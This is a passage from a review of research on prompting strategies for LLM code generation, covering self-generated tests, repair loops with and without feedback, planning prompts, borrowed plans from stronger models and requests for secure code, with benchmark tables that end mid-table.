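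AgentCoder and self-collaboration seem to have hindered o1-mini on HumanEval's problem 132, which asks whether a string of square brackets contains a nested pair. The model solved it with the bare prompt after 32 reasoning steps, but overlooked special cases when used with either system.

Wang, Sun and colleagues conclude that real execution feedback matters much more than the wording of the prompts. Their experiment supports this only in part, because it removed the test results and the extra attempts together. A model allowed to try again without seeing test results might have recovered some of the lost performance.

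### When the model's own tests are wrong

In AgentCoder, the model writes the tests, and it can misread the problem when writing a test just as it can when writing the program. In the Lost Cow problem, if the model takes 1, 2 and 4 as the lengths of successive walks, it will expect 1 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 13 for the input 6 3. A correct program prints 17 and fails this test, so the model may change it into a wrong one.

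Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured how often this happens. They had four models write ten tests per problem, then repair their programs for two rounds with details of any failed test. For comparison, the models also repaired their programs with correct tests. The scores on HumanEval+, in per cent, were:

| Model | First program | Repaired with correct tests | Repaired with its own tests |
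|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 |

All four models improved with correct tests but got worse with tests they wrote themselves. GPT-4o predicted the right output for 90% of its HumanEval tests, but a single wrong output is enough to fail a correct program, and only 59% of its test sets had no wrong outputs.

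The effect is worst on easy problems. Suppose GPT-4o writes programs for 100 problems and 88 are correct. If 41% of the test sets contain an error, about 36 correct programs will fail a test. At most 12 failures can come from wrong programs, so about three out of four failures will be false warnings. The real share may be lower, since the model probably writes worse tests for the problems it can't solve. But Chen, Tao and colleagues found more false warnings than true ones on both HumanEval and MBPP.

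On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, more of the programs are wrong, so more of the warnings are correct. GPT-4o's score there rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when it was told only that its program had failed, and to 48.0% when it was also given the details. None of the other three models had improved after two rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 55.8% with the verdict alone and fell to 49.3% with the details, perhaps because the model changes its program to match a wrong expected output.

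A third version used no expected outputs. The model received a record of how the variables changed while its program ran on a test input, and had to judge whether the program was correct. All four models gained between 0.5 and 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench.

Wang, Sun and colleagues saw similar damage when models translated programs from one language to another. One method, UniTrans, first has the model write test cases for the translation. With o1-mini translating Java to Python, UniTrans passed 90.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 95.4% for a prompt with one example, and used about 14 times as many reasoning tokens. The researchers checked the model's test cases by hand and found that they could be incomplete or flawed. Another method, LostinTransl, took its feedback from the benchmark's own tests and reached 97.8%. It had an advantage in this comparison because the same tests also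 determined its score.

### Tracing a sample by hand and running it

When a model traces the sample tests by hand instead of running them, it is only checking itself, and it can arrive at the expected answer even when the program is wrong. A hand trace can still help before any code is written, because it directs the model's attention to what the problem means. AlphaCodium uses both hand traces and real test runs, while the chain in Wang, Zhou and Chen's trial includes only a hand check.

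Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, treated explaining the samples and getting feedback from running them as separate parts of a prompt, so they could add or leave out the feedback. One of their prompts asks the model to explain how each of the first three sample inputs leads to its output before it writes code. When models had one attempt, this helped the smaller ones most. Larger models gained more from describing the helper functions they would need.

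### Sixty-three combinations of prompts

Zheng and colleagues collected eight "reasoning" prompts for the model to answer before it writes code, such as restating the problem in bullet points or naming the type of algorithm. They also collected six "instruction" prompts about how to write the code, for example with a comment before each line, or with a weak solution followed by a better one. Either part could also be absent, which gives 9 × 7 = 63 combinations. They tried every combination on CodeContests without returning any test results to the model.

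The table gives the percentage scores with no added prompt and with the best and worst combinations. Each model's best combination is the one with the highest pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 programs is correct.

| Model | pass@1, none | pass@1, best | pass@100, none | pass@100, best | pass@100, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 1.6 | 1.5 | 12.3 | 17.3 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 3.8 | 5.3 | 23.8 | 33.1 | 21.0 |
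| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 26.1 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.7 | 16.1 | 48.9 | 54.1 | 43.5 |

With 100 attempts (pass@100), the best combination raised scores by 3.3 to 9.3 points, and the larger model of each generation gained more. With one attempt (pass@1), it raised scores by at most 1.5 points and slightly lowered two of the four. Most users ask for one program, so pass@1 is more relevant to them. The pass@100 gains are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 63 combinations on the same problems they report.

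No combination of instructions was best for every model. Asking for a weak solution and then a better one worked well when the model had many attempts. This instruction combined well with restating the problem when the model had few attempts, and with describing helper functions when it had many. Asking the model to list its intermediate variables first often lowered the score. Some prompts led to brute-force plans, and the resulting programs were too slow for the time limit.

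Relative gains were larger on harder problems. On TACO, a set of contest problems at five difficulty levels, the best combination nearly doubled Llama 3.0 8B's pass@100 at the hardest level, from 2.1% to 3.9%. Each level has 200 problems, so the difference is only about four problems.

Zheng and colleagues found that one reasoning step gave the largest boost in every model, and that further steps left the score flat or reduced it. In a version where the models also received test results, Llama 3.1 70B reached 24.5% with one reasoning prompt and one instruction. Adding a second reasoning prompt before the code lowered the score by 2.0 points.

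### Three programs against three programs

A repair loop that writes three programs has two more chances than a bare prompt that writes one. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave every method the same number of programs. The model writes up to three, the sample tests choose one to submit, and the problem counts as solved if that program passes the hidden tests. These are the results on the 165 CodeContests test problems, in per cent, with a single bare attempt added for comparison:

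| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare, one program | 17.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Bare, three independent programs | 27.6 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| Up to three turns with test results | 23.1 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
| Up to three turns with test results and reasoning prompts | 31.5 | 31.5 | 40.1 |

For GPT-4o, the percentages correspond to about 28, 46, 38 and 52 solved problems. Repair with test results seems to solve ten more problems than one bare attempt, but it solves about seven fewer than three bare attempts. The two Llama models gained from repair at an equal budget, but by less than three percentage points.

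With the same prompt, three independent attempts solve about 17 more problems than one attempt, because running the sample tests can identify a working program. Test results are therefore useful even if the model never sees them.

Adding reasoning prompts to the repair turns gave all three models their best score. The version that worked best for the Llama 3.1 models used a reasoning prompt only after a failed attempt, which avoids the extra text on problems the model can already solve.

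That last comparison still isn't quite equal, because it counts programs and ignores the text around them. With Llama 3.1 70B, text other than code made up 37% of the response without reasoning prompts and 57% with them. If the code is equally long in both cases, the responses with reasoning are longer by a factor of

(1 / 0.43) / (1 / 0.63) ≈ 1.47

The model therefore generates about as much text for three programs with reasoning as for 4.4 without it. It also has to reread its earlier programs at each repair turn. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the fairest comparison would count every token the model reads or writes.

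More detailed feedback did not help much either. Llama 3.1 70B scored 28.8% when it was told only that its program had failed, 29.5% when it was given the failed tests, and 26.5% with the full debugger output that LDB provides. Three independent attempts gave 27.3%. The more detail the models received, the more closely their next program resembled the last. Small changes are fine for fixing a small bug, but on contest problems the whole approach is often wrong and the model has to start over.

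Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, presents a more favourable case for repair. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 had up to four chances to fix each failed HumanEval program after seeing the error message. All of them improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points. They could not have got worse, because the benchmark's own tests decided when to stop, and a program that passed was never changed again. The comparison with five independent programs, which covered four of the models, is more informative:

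| Model | Repair | Tokens | Five independent programs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Repair did better with two models, tied with one and did worse with the smallest. Arimbur also concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens, but repair stopped at the first success, while the other method always wrote five programs.

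For Llama 3.3 70B, five programs per problem took 231,000 tokens, or about 46,000 for each round of 164 problems. The first attempt solves about 83%, so with the same stopping rule at most 17% of the problems would need four more programs:

46,000 + 4 × 0.17 × 46,000 ≈ 77,000

This is well below the 112,000 tokens that repair used. The estimate assumes that harder problems don't need much longer programs, but it still casts doubt on the claimed saving.

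The models fixed about 77% of name errors, such as undefined variables, but only about 45% of wrong results. The error message for an undefined variable includes its name, whereas a wrong result shows only that there is a mistake somewhere in the code.

### Trying to repair a program without test results

Giving a model several attempts combines three effects: another draw, a look at its own failed program, and the information in the test results. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated them with something like a drug trial's placebo. Small Qwen2.5-Coder models wrote a program for each of 378 MBPP+ problems and had up to eight retries if it failed. In one condition, the model just received the bare prompt again. In another, it saw its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect, with no further information. The share of problems solved within those retries,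 in per cent, was:

| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Bare prompt again | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a written diagnosis first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Asking the smallest model again from scratch gained 18.3 points over the first program, compared with an apparent gain of 12.2 from repair with test output. The test output had no significant advantage over the empty notice at any model size, and the 7B model did about equally well in all four retry conditions.

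Verma thinks models anchor on the failed program. Models that saw it wrote a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. The longer prompt itself doesn't seem to cause the harm, since adding two solved problems had no significant effect. A second family of models, DeepSeek-Coder, showed the same pattern. In both families, the penalty was smaller when the first programs were better, which fits Arimbur's better repair results with larger models.

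The bare notice is the closest these experiments come to a self-check, but it still gives the model real information, because the program had failed the benchmark's tests. In a true self-check, the model has to judge for itself whether the program is wrong, and it may "correct" one that was fine.

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering*, tested methods without such information. They ran six prompting strategies on open models and measured the electricity used. Two of the strategies check the code before answering, but only for valid syntax, so they cannot detect a wrong result. The following are averages per problem on HumanEval+ and part of MBPP+, for the eight models of 7 to 34 billion parameters that the main comparison kept:

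| Strategy | pass@1 | Energy (watt-hours) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 61.8% | 0.34 | 878 |
| Step-by-step | 63.9% | 0.37 | 707 |
| Program-of-thought, with syntax check | 59.3% | 0.93 | 1,858 |
| ReAct, a loop of reasoning and syntax checks | 59.6% | 1.40 | 5,889 |
| Least-to-most, which solves the problem in parts | 57.9% | 1.68 | 5,006 |
| Self-consistency, the most common of five answers | 65.8% | 1.81 | 3,530 |

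Both strategies with syntax checks did worse than a direct request and used about three to four times as much energy. Least-to-most, the strategy most like a staged chain, did worst. Self-consistency scored highest, but it beat the step-by-step prompt by less than two points and used five times as much energy.

Formatting may explain part of the losses. The software that ran the prompts required answers in a fixed structure, and a strategy with more steps has more chances to break it. The structure also affected the token counts. Some reasoning models wrote their reasoning into the answer when given a direct request, which is probably why the step-by-step prompt used fewer tokens.

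### Removing stages on larger jobs

HumanEval functions are only a few lines long, so there is little to divide into stages. Dividing the work may help more in larger jobs. *AgentModernize* (2026) reports that its staged system for rewriting old business software averaged 23.8% over eight scenarios without feedback, compared with 12.4% for a single prompt and 4.5% for a step-by-step prompt. With feedback, the average was about the same, at 23.0%. Feedback raised three scenarios from zero to between 25% and 53%, but in another, a series of bad corrections lowered the score from 75.8% to 12.1%. Keeping the best version so far, instead of the latest, would have prevented that loss.

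More attempts did not make up for missing stages in chip design either. According to *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), repeatedly generating the code directly produced a working version of only one of seven designs, while generating it once and then repeatedly repairing it worked for two. This paper and *AgentModernize* both test their own systems on very few cases, so they are weak evidence for staging in general.

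Removing stages one at a time can also underestimate their combined effect. In *EviRepair* (2026), a system for fixing security flaws, one group of agents diagnoses the flaw and another writes the fix. Replacing the first group with a single agent lowered the success rate from 73.0% to 69.1%, and replacing the second lowered it to 67.8%. Replacing both lowered it to 60.9%, a loss of 12.2 points, while the separate losses add up to only 9.1. Each group checks its work, so one can catch some of the errors that the other misses.

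The most recent models in these studies date from late 2025. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, used them as coding agents, which read files, edit code and run commands in a software repository over many steps. The agents worked on 500 real bug reports and feature requests, first with the standard prompt and then with one that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files:

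| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of solved tasks is significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 new tasks but no longer solved 27 others. For Kimi, the plausible change ranges from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the tests may have helped, but they accounted for about half of the tokens it read.

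The agents that wrote no test files could still run the repository's existing tests and try out short pieces of code. The experiment therefore measures how much extra tests help an agent that can already run its code. When agents did write test files, the files contained far more statements that print a value than statements that check one, so the agents were often using them to see what the program did.

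## Swapping the plan: whether its form or its content helps

Removing the planning stage can show that a plan matters, but not whether its form or its content matters. A plan's form includes its length, style and position above the code, and its content is the method it describes. The form could help by itself if a model codes better after any text about the problem. Otherwise, a plan helps only when its method is right.

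To separate the effect of a plan's form from that of its content, researchers keep the model and the problem fixed and swap the plan the model reads before it writes code. In the plan for the Lost Cow, for example, one line sets the next turning point at `x + offset`. Replacing `x` with `here` gives a plan of the same length and style that measures each walk from the wrong place. If a model did equally well with both versions, the benefit would have to come from the form.

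### Comments borrowed from a stronger model

Pan, Sun and colleagues made such swaps in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, using the 1,055 problems in a later edition of LiveCodeBench. Three strong models (Grok-4.1-Fast, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7) wrote programs that began with 5 to 15 lines of comments on the approach, the key observations, the edge cases and the running time. The researchers kept only the comments and put them at the start of a weaker model's answer, as though the weaker model had written them. The weaker model then continued with the code. Four weaker models made 12 pairings, with these average changes in pass@1:

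| Text above the code | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Comments from a program that passed | +17.2 |
| The same comments with their lines shuffled | +11.7 |
| Comments from a program that failed | +0.1 |
| Comments from a program that passed, with one error added (four pairings) | −0.6 |
| Random text of the same length | −17.9 |
| Comments for a different problem | −20.8 |

In the baseline for these changes, the weaker models were also told to begin with comments, and they wrote their own. The 17.2 points are therefore the gain from replacing a model's own plan with a stronger model's correct one, not the gain over a bare prompt.

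The comments from failed programs are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from problems that were too hard for the strong model. The weaker models solved only 1% to 11% of these problems with their own comments, so a wrong plan could hardly lower their scores, and even a good plan might not have raised them.

Adding errors to the correct comments is a better test because the problems stay the same. A language model changed one central point in each correct set of comments, such as the name of the algorithm or a key condition, and left about three quarters of the lines unchanged. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of these problems with its own comments, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2% with the corrupted ones. The other three models' scores also fell to roughly what they had been with their own comments. Since the corrupted comments had the same length, style and confident tone as the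 correct ones, the gain must have come from the method the correct comments described.

Even so, the models did not follow every wrong plan. Gemma-4-E4B still solved 74.2% of the problems with corrupted comments above its code, so it must have ignored or corrected many of the errors, unless some of the changes were harmless. That is possible, because Pan and colleagues checked only 50 of the changes by hand.

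Other changes of form made little difference. Rewording the correct comments, shortening them or adding phrases such as "I think" changed the scores of two models by between −2.7 and +3.4 points. Making the comments vague, for example by giving a broad category instead of the algorithm's name, lowered the scores by 7.0 points with Qwen3-8B and 5.3 with Seed-Coder-8B, around two fifths of the gain from the precise comments.

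Shuffling the lines preserved 68% of the gain, which suggests that the comments work more as separate hints than as a sequence of steps. However, the published example numbers its steps, and a model could use such numbers to recover the order.

That example also shows that a useful hint may contain very little. In an easy LeetCode problem, someone has typed a word and may have held down one key for too long, and the program must count the words they could have intended. For `abbcccc`, these are the word as typed, one word with a shorter run of b and three with a shorter run of c, so the answer is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. Without the borrowed comments, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the runs, which gives 1 × 2 × 4 = 8. It solved the problem when given the comments, which contained an instruction to add instead.

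Random text and comments written for another problem lowered scores most on easy problems. With Gemini's comments for the wrong problem, Qwen3-8B lost 52 points on easy problems and 15 on hard ones. Evidently, the mere presence of extra text above the code doesn't help. But a model writing its own plan would rarely write one for an entirely different problem, so these losses are weak evidence about the risks of ordinary planning.

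Pan and colleagues found the same pattern when models wrote whole classes for real Java and C# projects. In Java, correct comments fixed 41 attempts and broke 16, while comments for a different task fixed 18 and broke 65.

### Fourteen models write their own plans

A staged chain normally has no stronger model to supply the plan, so the same team tested whether 14 models could get a similar benefit from prompts alone. They compared the default prompt, which has no instruction about comments, with nine others. The table shows the two most relevant of these. One has an instruction to leave out all comments, and the other has an instruction to write the plan in comments above the code, in the same wording the strong models had received. Figures are pass@1 percentages.

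| Model | Comments forbidden | Default | Plan first | Plan first against default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 84.8 | 85.1 | 83.7 | −1.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 65.6 | 72.5 | 66.7 | −5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.5 | 69.1 | 55.4 | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 64.2 | 64.6 | 51.1 | −13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.2 | 64.3 | 70.4 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 58.3 | 59.8 | 61.3 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 46.1 | 59.6 | 57.6 | −2.0 |
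| MiMo-V2-Flash | 56.3 | 55.9 | 46.9 | −9.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 39.2 | 53.7 | 54.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 43.5 | 45.3 | 33.7 | −11.6 |
| Mistral-Small-2603 | 42.5 | 44.2 | 45.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4 | 37.0 | 39.2 | +2.2 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 35.4 | 33.4 | 32.3 | −1.1 |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 19.4 | −2.7 |

Asking for a plan first lowered the average score by 3.5 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, one model had a significant gain (DeepSeek-V3.2) and five had significant losses (Gemini, GPT-OSS, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, MiMo and Llama).

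Planning itself probably doesn't cause the largest losses. Pan and colleagues also gave Gemini and GPT-OSS-120B a self-planning prompt, which asks for numbered steps and edge cases in comments above the code, and a two-call version, in which the model writes the plan in one response and the program in the next. Across these four tests, scores changed by between −0.6 and +1.9 points, and none of the changes was significant. The plan-first prompt asked for nearly the same thing but lowered GPT-OSS's score by 13.7 points, so something in its wording must have caused most of the drop. GPT-OSS even gained 7.2 points from a prompt that asked for comments throughout the code explaining what each part does and why.

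Forbidding comments lowered Gemma's score by 14.5 points and GPT-5.4-Nano's by 13.5. Both models write many comments by default, which suggests that they already use them to plan. If so, telling them to plan would add little, and forbidding comments would remove useful planning. A code-only rule like the one in the trial by Wang, Zhou and Chen could therefore handicap the bare prompt on some models.

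For the four weaker models, the paper concludes that a model's own comments recover at most about 24% of the benefit of borrowed ones. The figure compares Qwen3-8B's gain of 4.4 points, from a prompt for detailed comments before each major block, with an average gain of 18.1 points from correct borrowed comments. But the 18.1 points cover only the problems that the strong models solved, while the 4.4 points cover all of them. Over all the problems, borrowed comments raised Qwen3-8B's score by 15.0 points, which would make the share 29%. Qwen3-8B's result is also the best of 36 (nine prompts and four models), and none of the other 35 was a significant gain.

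### One model plans, another writes the code

In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wentao Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) passed complete plans between models. They used 175 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025 and 217 functions from Code2Bench, a set built from recently published code. Each planner wrote three plans per problem, and each coder wrote one program from every plan. The researchers compared the average score of the three programs with the score of one program written directly from the problem. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning where possible.

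The most striking pair used Qwen3.5-27B to plan and Qwen3-4B to write the code. It solved 37.71% of the LiveCodeBench problems, while Qwen3-32B, with eight times as many parameters as the coder, solved 27.43% directly. The comparison somewhat favors the pair, because Qwen3.5-27B belongs to a newer generation and solved 46.86% by itself. Handing the coding to Qwen3-4B therefore lost about nine points.

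A weak planner can also lower a stronger coder's score. Qwen3.8-27B solved 58.29% directly but only 50.86% with plans from Qwen3.5-27B. With plans from GPT-5.6-Sol, it reached 71.05%, more than the 66.86% GPT-5.6-Sol scored when it wrote both the plan and the code.

Most users would give the whole job to one model, so the more useful comparison is between a model coding directly and the same model following its own plan. Wentao Wang and colleagues don't focus on this, but their tables contain the figures for 14 models. The scores are in per cent, and the fourth column shows what each model achieved with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans instead:

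| Model | LiveCodeBench, direct | LiveCodeBench, own plan | LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.6-Sol's plan | Code2Bench, direct | Code2Bench, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 50.1 | 24.9 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.6 | 26.3 | 51.2 | 24.9 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.0 | 30.3 | 55.2 | 32.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 68.0 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
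| Gemma-3-4B | 18.9 | 17.1 | 26.1 | 21.2 | 18.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 25.1 | 44.8 | 28.6 | 25.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.3 | 27.6 | 52.0 | 30.9 | 27.0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 23.4 | 19.4 | 40.2 | 24.9 | 18.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.1 | 25.9 | 52.4 | 28.6 | 23.4 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.6 | 29.5 | 56.6 | 30.4 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7 | 50.7 | 72.2 | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
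| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7 | 66.9 | – | 36.9 | 41.2 |

The models scored an average of 1.1 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 1.4 lower on Code2Bench when they followed their own plans. Following GPT-5.6-Sol's plans raised the other 13 models' LiveCodeBench scores by an average of 20 points over coding directly.

The effect of a model's own plan seems to depend more on the model's family than on its size. The Qwen models and GPT-5.6-Sol gained in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the Gemma, Ministral and DeepSeek models lost in all 16. With only 175 and 217 problems, most of the individual differences are small enough to be chance. Sixteen losses out of 16 are less likely to be chance, but related models tend to fail on the same problems, so the losses are not fully independent.

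The planning prompt may have caused some of the losses. It allowed only a numbered final plan and forbade deliberation, self-correction and discarded approaches. With built-in reasoning off, the planning model had to choose a method without first working through the problem. The direct prompt may have been less strict. The researchers took the last block of code from each answer, so a model could have reasoned in the text above it.

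The prompt also forbade pseudo-code, so these results don't directly measure a chain that begins with pseudo-code. A pseudo-code plan would settle more details in advance, which could prevent slips in the program or commit the model to more mistakes.

### Translating a correct solution

Several teams have given models a correct method from the start, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in finding one. Jiang and colleagues did this as early as 2023, using plans derived from correct programs to estimate the most that self-planning could achieve.

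Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating Language-Coding from Problem-Solving*, collected accepted LeetCode solutions and had DeepSeek-R1 turn them into pseudo-code without language-specific features. Ten models, most of them small, then wrote programs from either the problem or the pseudo-code. In Python, the pseudo-code raised average pass@1 from 38% to 75%, with a rise from 9% to 58% on hard problems and from 63% to 83% on easy ones. It removed about 60% of the failures in Python but only 25% in Rust, where pass@1 rose from 28% to 46%. In a language the models know less well, more of the difficulty lies in writing the code.

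These figures may overstate the value of a method, because pseudo-code made from a finished program can also contain the correct loop limits and special cases. Wu and colleagues also dropped 22 items on which every model failed with the pseudo-code. They thought most of those had faulty pseudo-code, but some may just have been hard to translate. The same caution applies to *Code Is More Than Text* (2026), in which Qwen3-14B solved 98% of 100 basic Python exercises from pseudo-code based on the reference solutions, compared with 54% on that benchmark without it.

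Explanations by human experts give away less of the program. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, tested 19 models on 83 contest problems with official explanations by the people who had set or tested them. Each model wrote C++ programs with no plan, with an explanation it had written itself, and with the official one. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Plan | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third | All problems |
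|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 22.2 | 8.0 | 23.2 |
| Model's own | 43.1 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 23.1 |
| Expert's | 59.9 | 39.1 | 16.5 | 37.7 |

On average, the models' own plans made no difference, but results varied widely between models. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.9% to 45.8% with its own plans, slightly higher than the 43.4% it reached with the experts' plans, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 41.0% to 31.3% with its own. Even with an expert's explanation, the models failed on more than three fifths of the problems on average. Official explanations often assume that the reader knows standard contest techniques, so a model may still have to work out much of the algorithm.

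*Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026) presents 300 everyday programming tasks with pseudo-code. It describes three ways to use them: with the problem alone, the pseudo-code alone, or both. It doesn't report separate results for the three, so it doesn't settle how much the pseudo-code contributes. It instead compares direct answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a staged system in which the same model writes pseudo-code, then a program, then tests, and software runs the tests.

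GPT-5 graded the direct answers at 4.31 out of 5 and the staged ones at 4.78. This is weak evidence for pseudo-code, because the staged system also had execution feedback and part of the grade was for following the benchmark's pseudo-code, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. Rahman and colleagues report a test pass rate of 84.6% for their system on 100 tasks, but do not report one for the direct answers.

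### What borrowed plans imply for a model's own chain

One objection to all the experiments with borrowed plans is that they measure transferred knowledge. When a plan from Claude Opus 4.7 includes which algorithm to use, Qwen3-8B receives part of the solution. Its higher score then shows that the hint was good, but gives little evidence about whether planning itself helps Qwen.

The objection is right about what the gain measures, but a simple formula shows why the experiments are still useful. Let q be the probability that a model's plan is correct, a its success rate with a correct plan, and b its success rate with a wrong one. Then

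pass rate with a plan = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Experiments with correct borrowed plans set q close to 1, so they measure a. A model's own chain has to live with the q that the model can achieve. If d is its success rate without a plan, the chain helps only when

q > (d − b) / (a − b)

In a study by Hadhoud and colleagues, an expert contestant judged 15 of 22 plans by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to be correct. Twelve of the 15 led to working programs, and none of the seven wrong ones did, so a is roughly 0.8 and b is roughly 0. A model with those rates that solves half of the problems directly would need to write a correct plan more than 62.5% of the time for planning to help. The sample is tiny, and correct plans are more common on easy problems, so the true threshold could be quite different. Still, under the formula, a and the value of borrowed plans can be high even when a model's own plans have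 no effect on average.

An older experiment avoids the objection because the model used only its own plans. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Evan Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mini write five short solution sketches for each of 75 problems that it solved only some of the time, then 25 programs from each sketch. With the sketch fixed, the success rate moved towards either 0% or 100%, as expected if the method in the sketch largely decides the result. However, Wang and colleagues didn't check which sketches were correct, and any shared text would make the 25 programs more alike.

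A model's own chain can therefore help in two main ways. It can raise q, by giving the model room to reason or by exposing a wrong plan before the model writes any code. It can also raise a, by making the program follow a good plan more reliably. The chain in the trial by Wang, Zhou and Chen could have done either on the olympiad problems, while the problem-specific hints are closer to borrowed comments.

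## General guidelines: prompt experiments, repository trials and surveys

General guidelines are unlikely to help a model solve a problem beyond its ability, but they may prompt it to do things it is capable of but omits by default. The guidelines in the trial by Wang, Zhou and Chen and the "best practices" role tested by Khojah and colleagues were meant to improve style and efficiency, and the results were mixed. Security is a clearer test, because a program can do everything the user asked for and still be easy to attack.

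### One-line requests for secure code

In an early experiment, Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 150 tasks for which a naive solution is likely to be insecure. They varied the request and counted weaknesses in the Python programs with Bandit, a tool that scans code for known insecure patterns. The results for GPT-4 were:

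| Request | Valid programs out of 150 | Average lines | Weaknesses per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 144 | 17 | 0.76 |
| The word "secure" added | 149 | 22 | 0.66 |
| The role of a security expert | 147 | 19 | 0.67 |
| Measures against the weakness this task invites | 145 | 28 | 0.60 |
| Prevent the top weaknesses in a public catalogue | 147 | 27 | 0.46 |
| Secure code, then a security review and a revision | 143 | 40 | 0.27 |

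The last three requests significantly reduced the number of weaknesses per line, but that measure favours long programs. With the request that mentions the catalogue, weaknesses fell by 67% per line but only 40% per program. None of the differences was significant with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

Surprisingly, the general request that mentions the catalogue did at least as well as the one written for each task. Perhaps the task-specific request focused the model on one weakness, while Bandit counted all of them. Tony and colleagues read each program to judge whether it did its job but didn't run functional tests, so the number of valid programs is only a rough measure of correctness.

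Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, ran a stricter test with newer models. They took 150 vulnerabilities from real projects, removed the code around each one, and had coding agents rewrite it from a description that never mentions security. They removed a function, a whole file or a larger part of the repository, which made 450 tasks. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded. In one task, the agent had to rewrite a Java service that imports uploaded files. Kimi-K3's version passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because its default parser let an uploaded file choose which Java classes to load. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the parser's safe setting.

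The researchers then reran four of the agents with one sentence added to every task, which asked for working code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". These are the percentages of tasks passed without and with the reminder:

| Model | Works, without | Works, with | Works and is secure, without | Works and is secure, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 | 87.6 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
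| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 91.8 | 22.0 | 37.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 21.3 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 70.4 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

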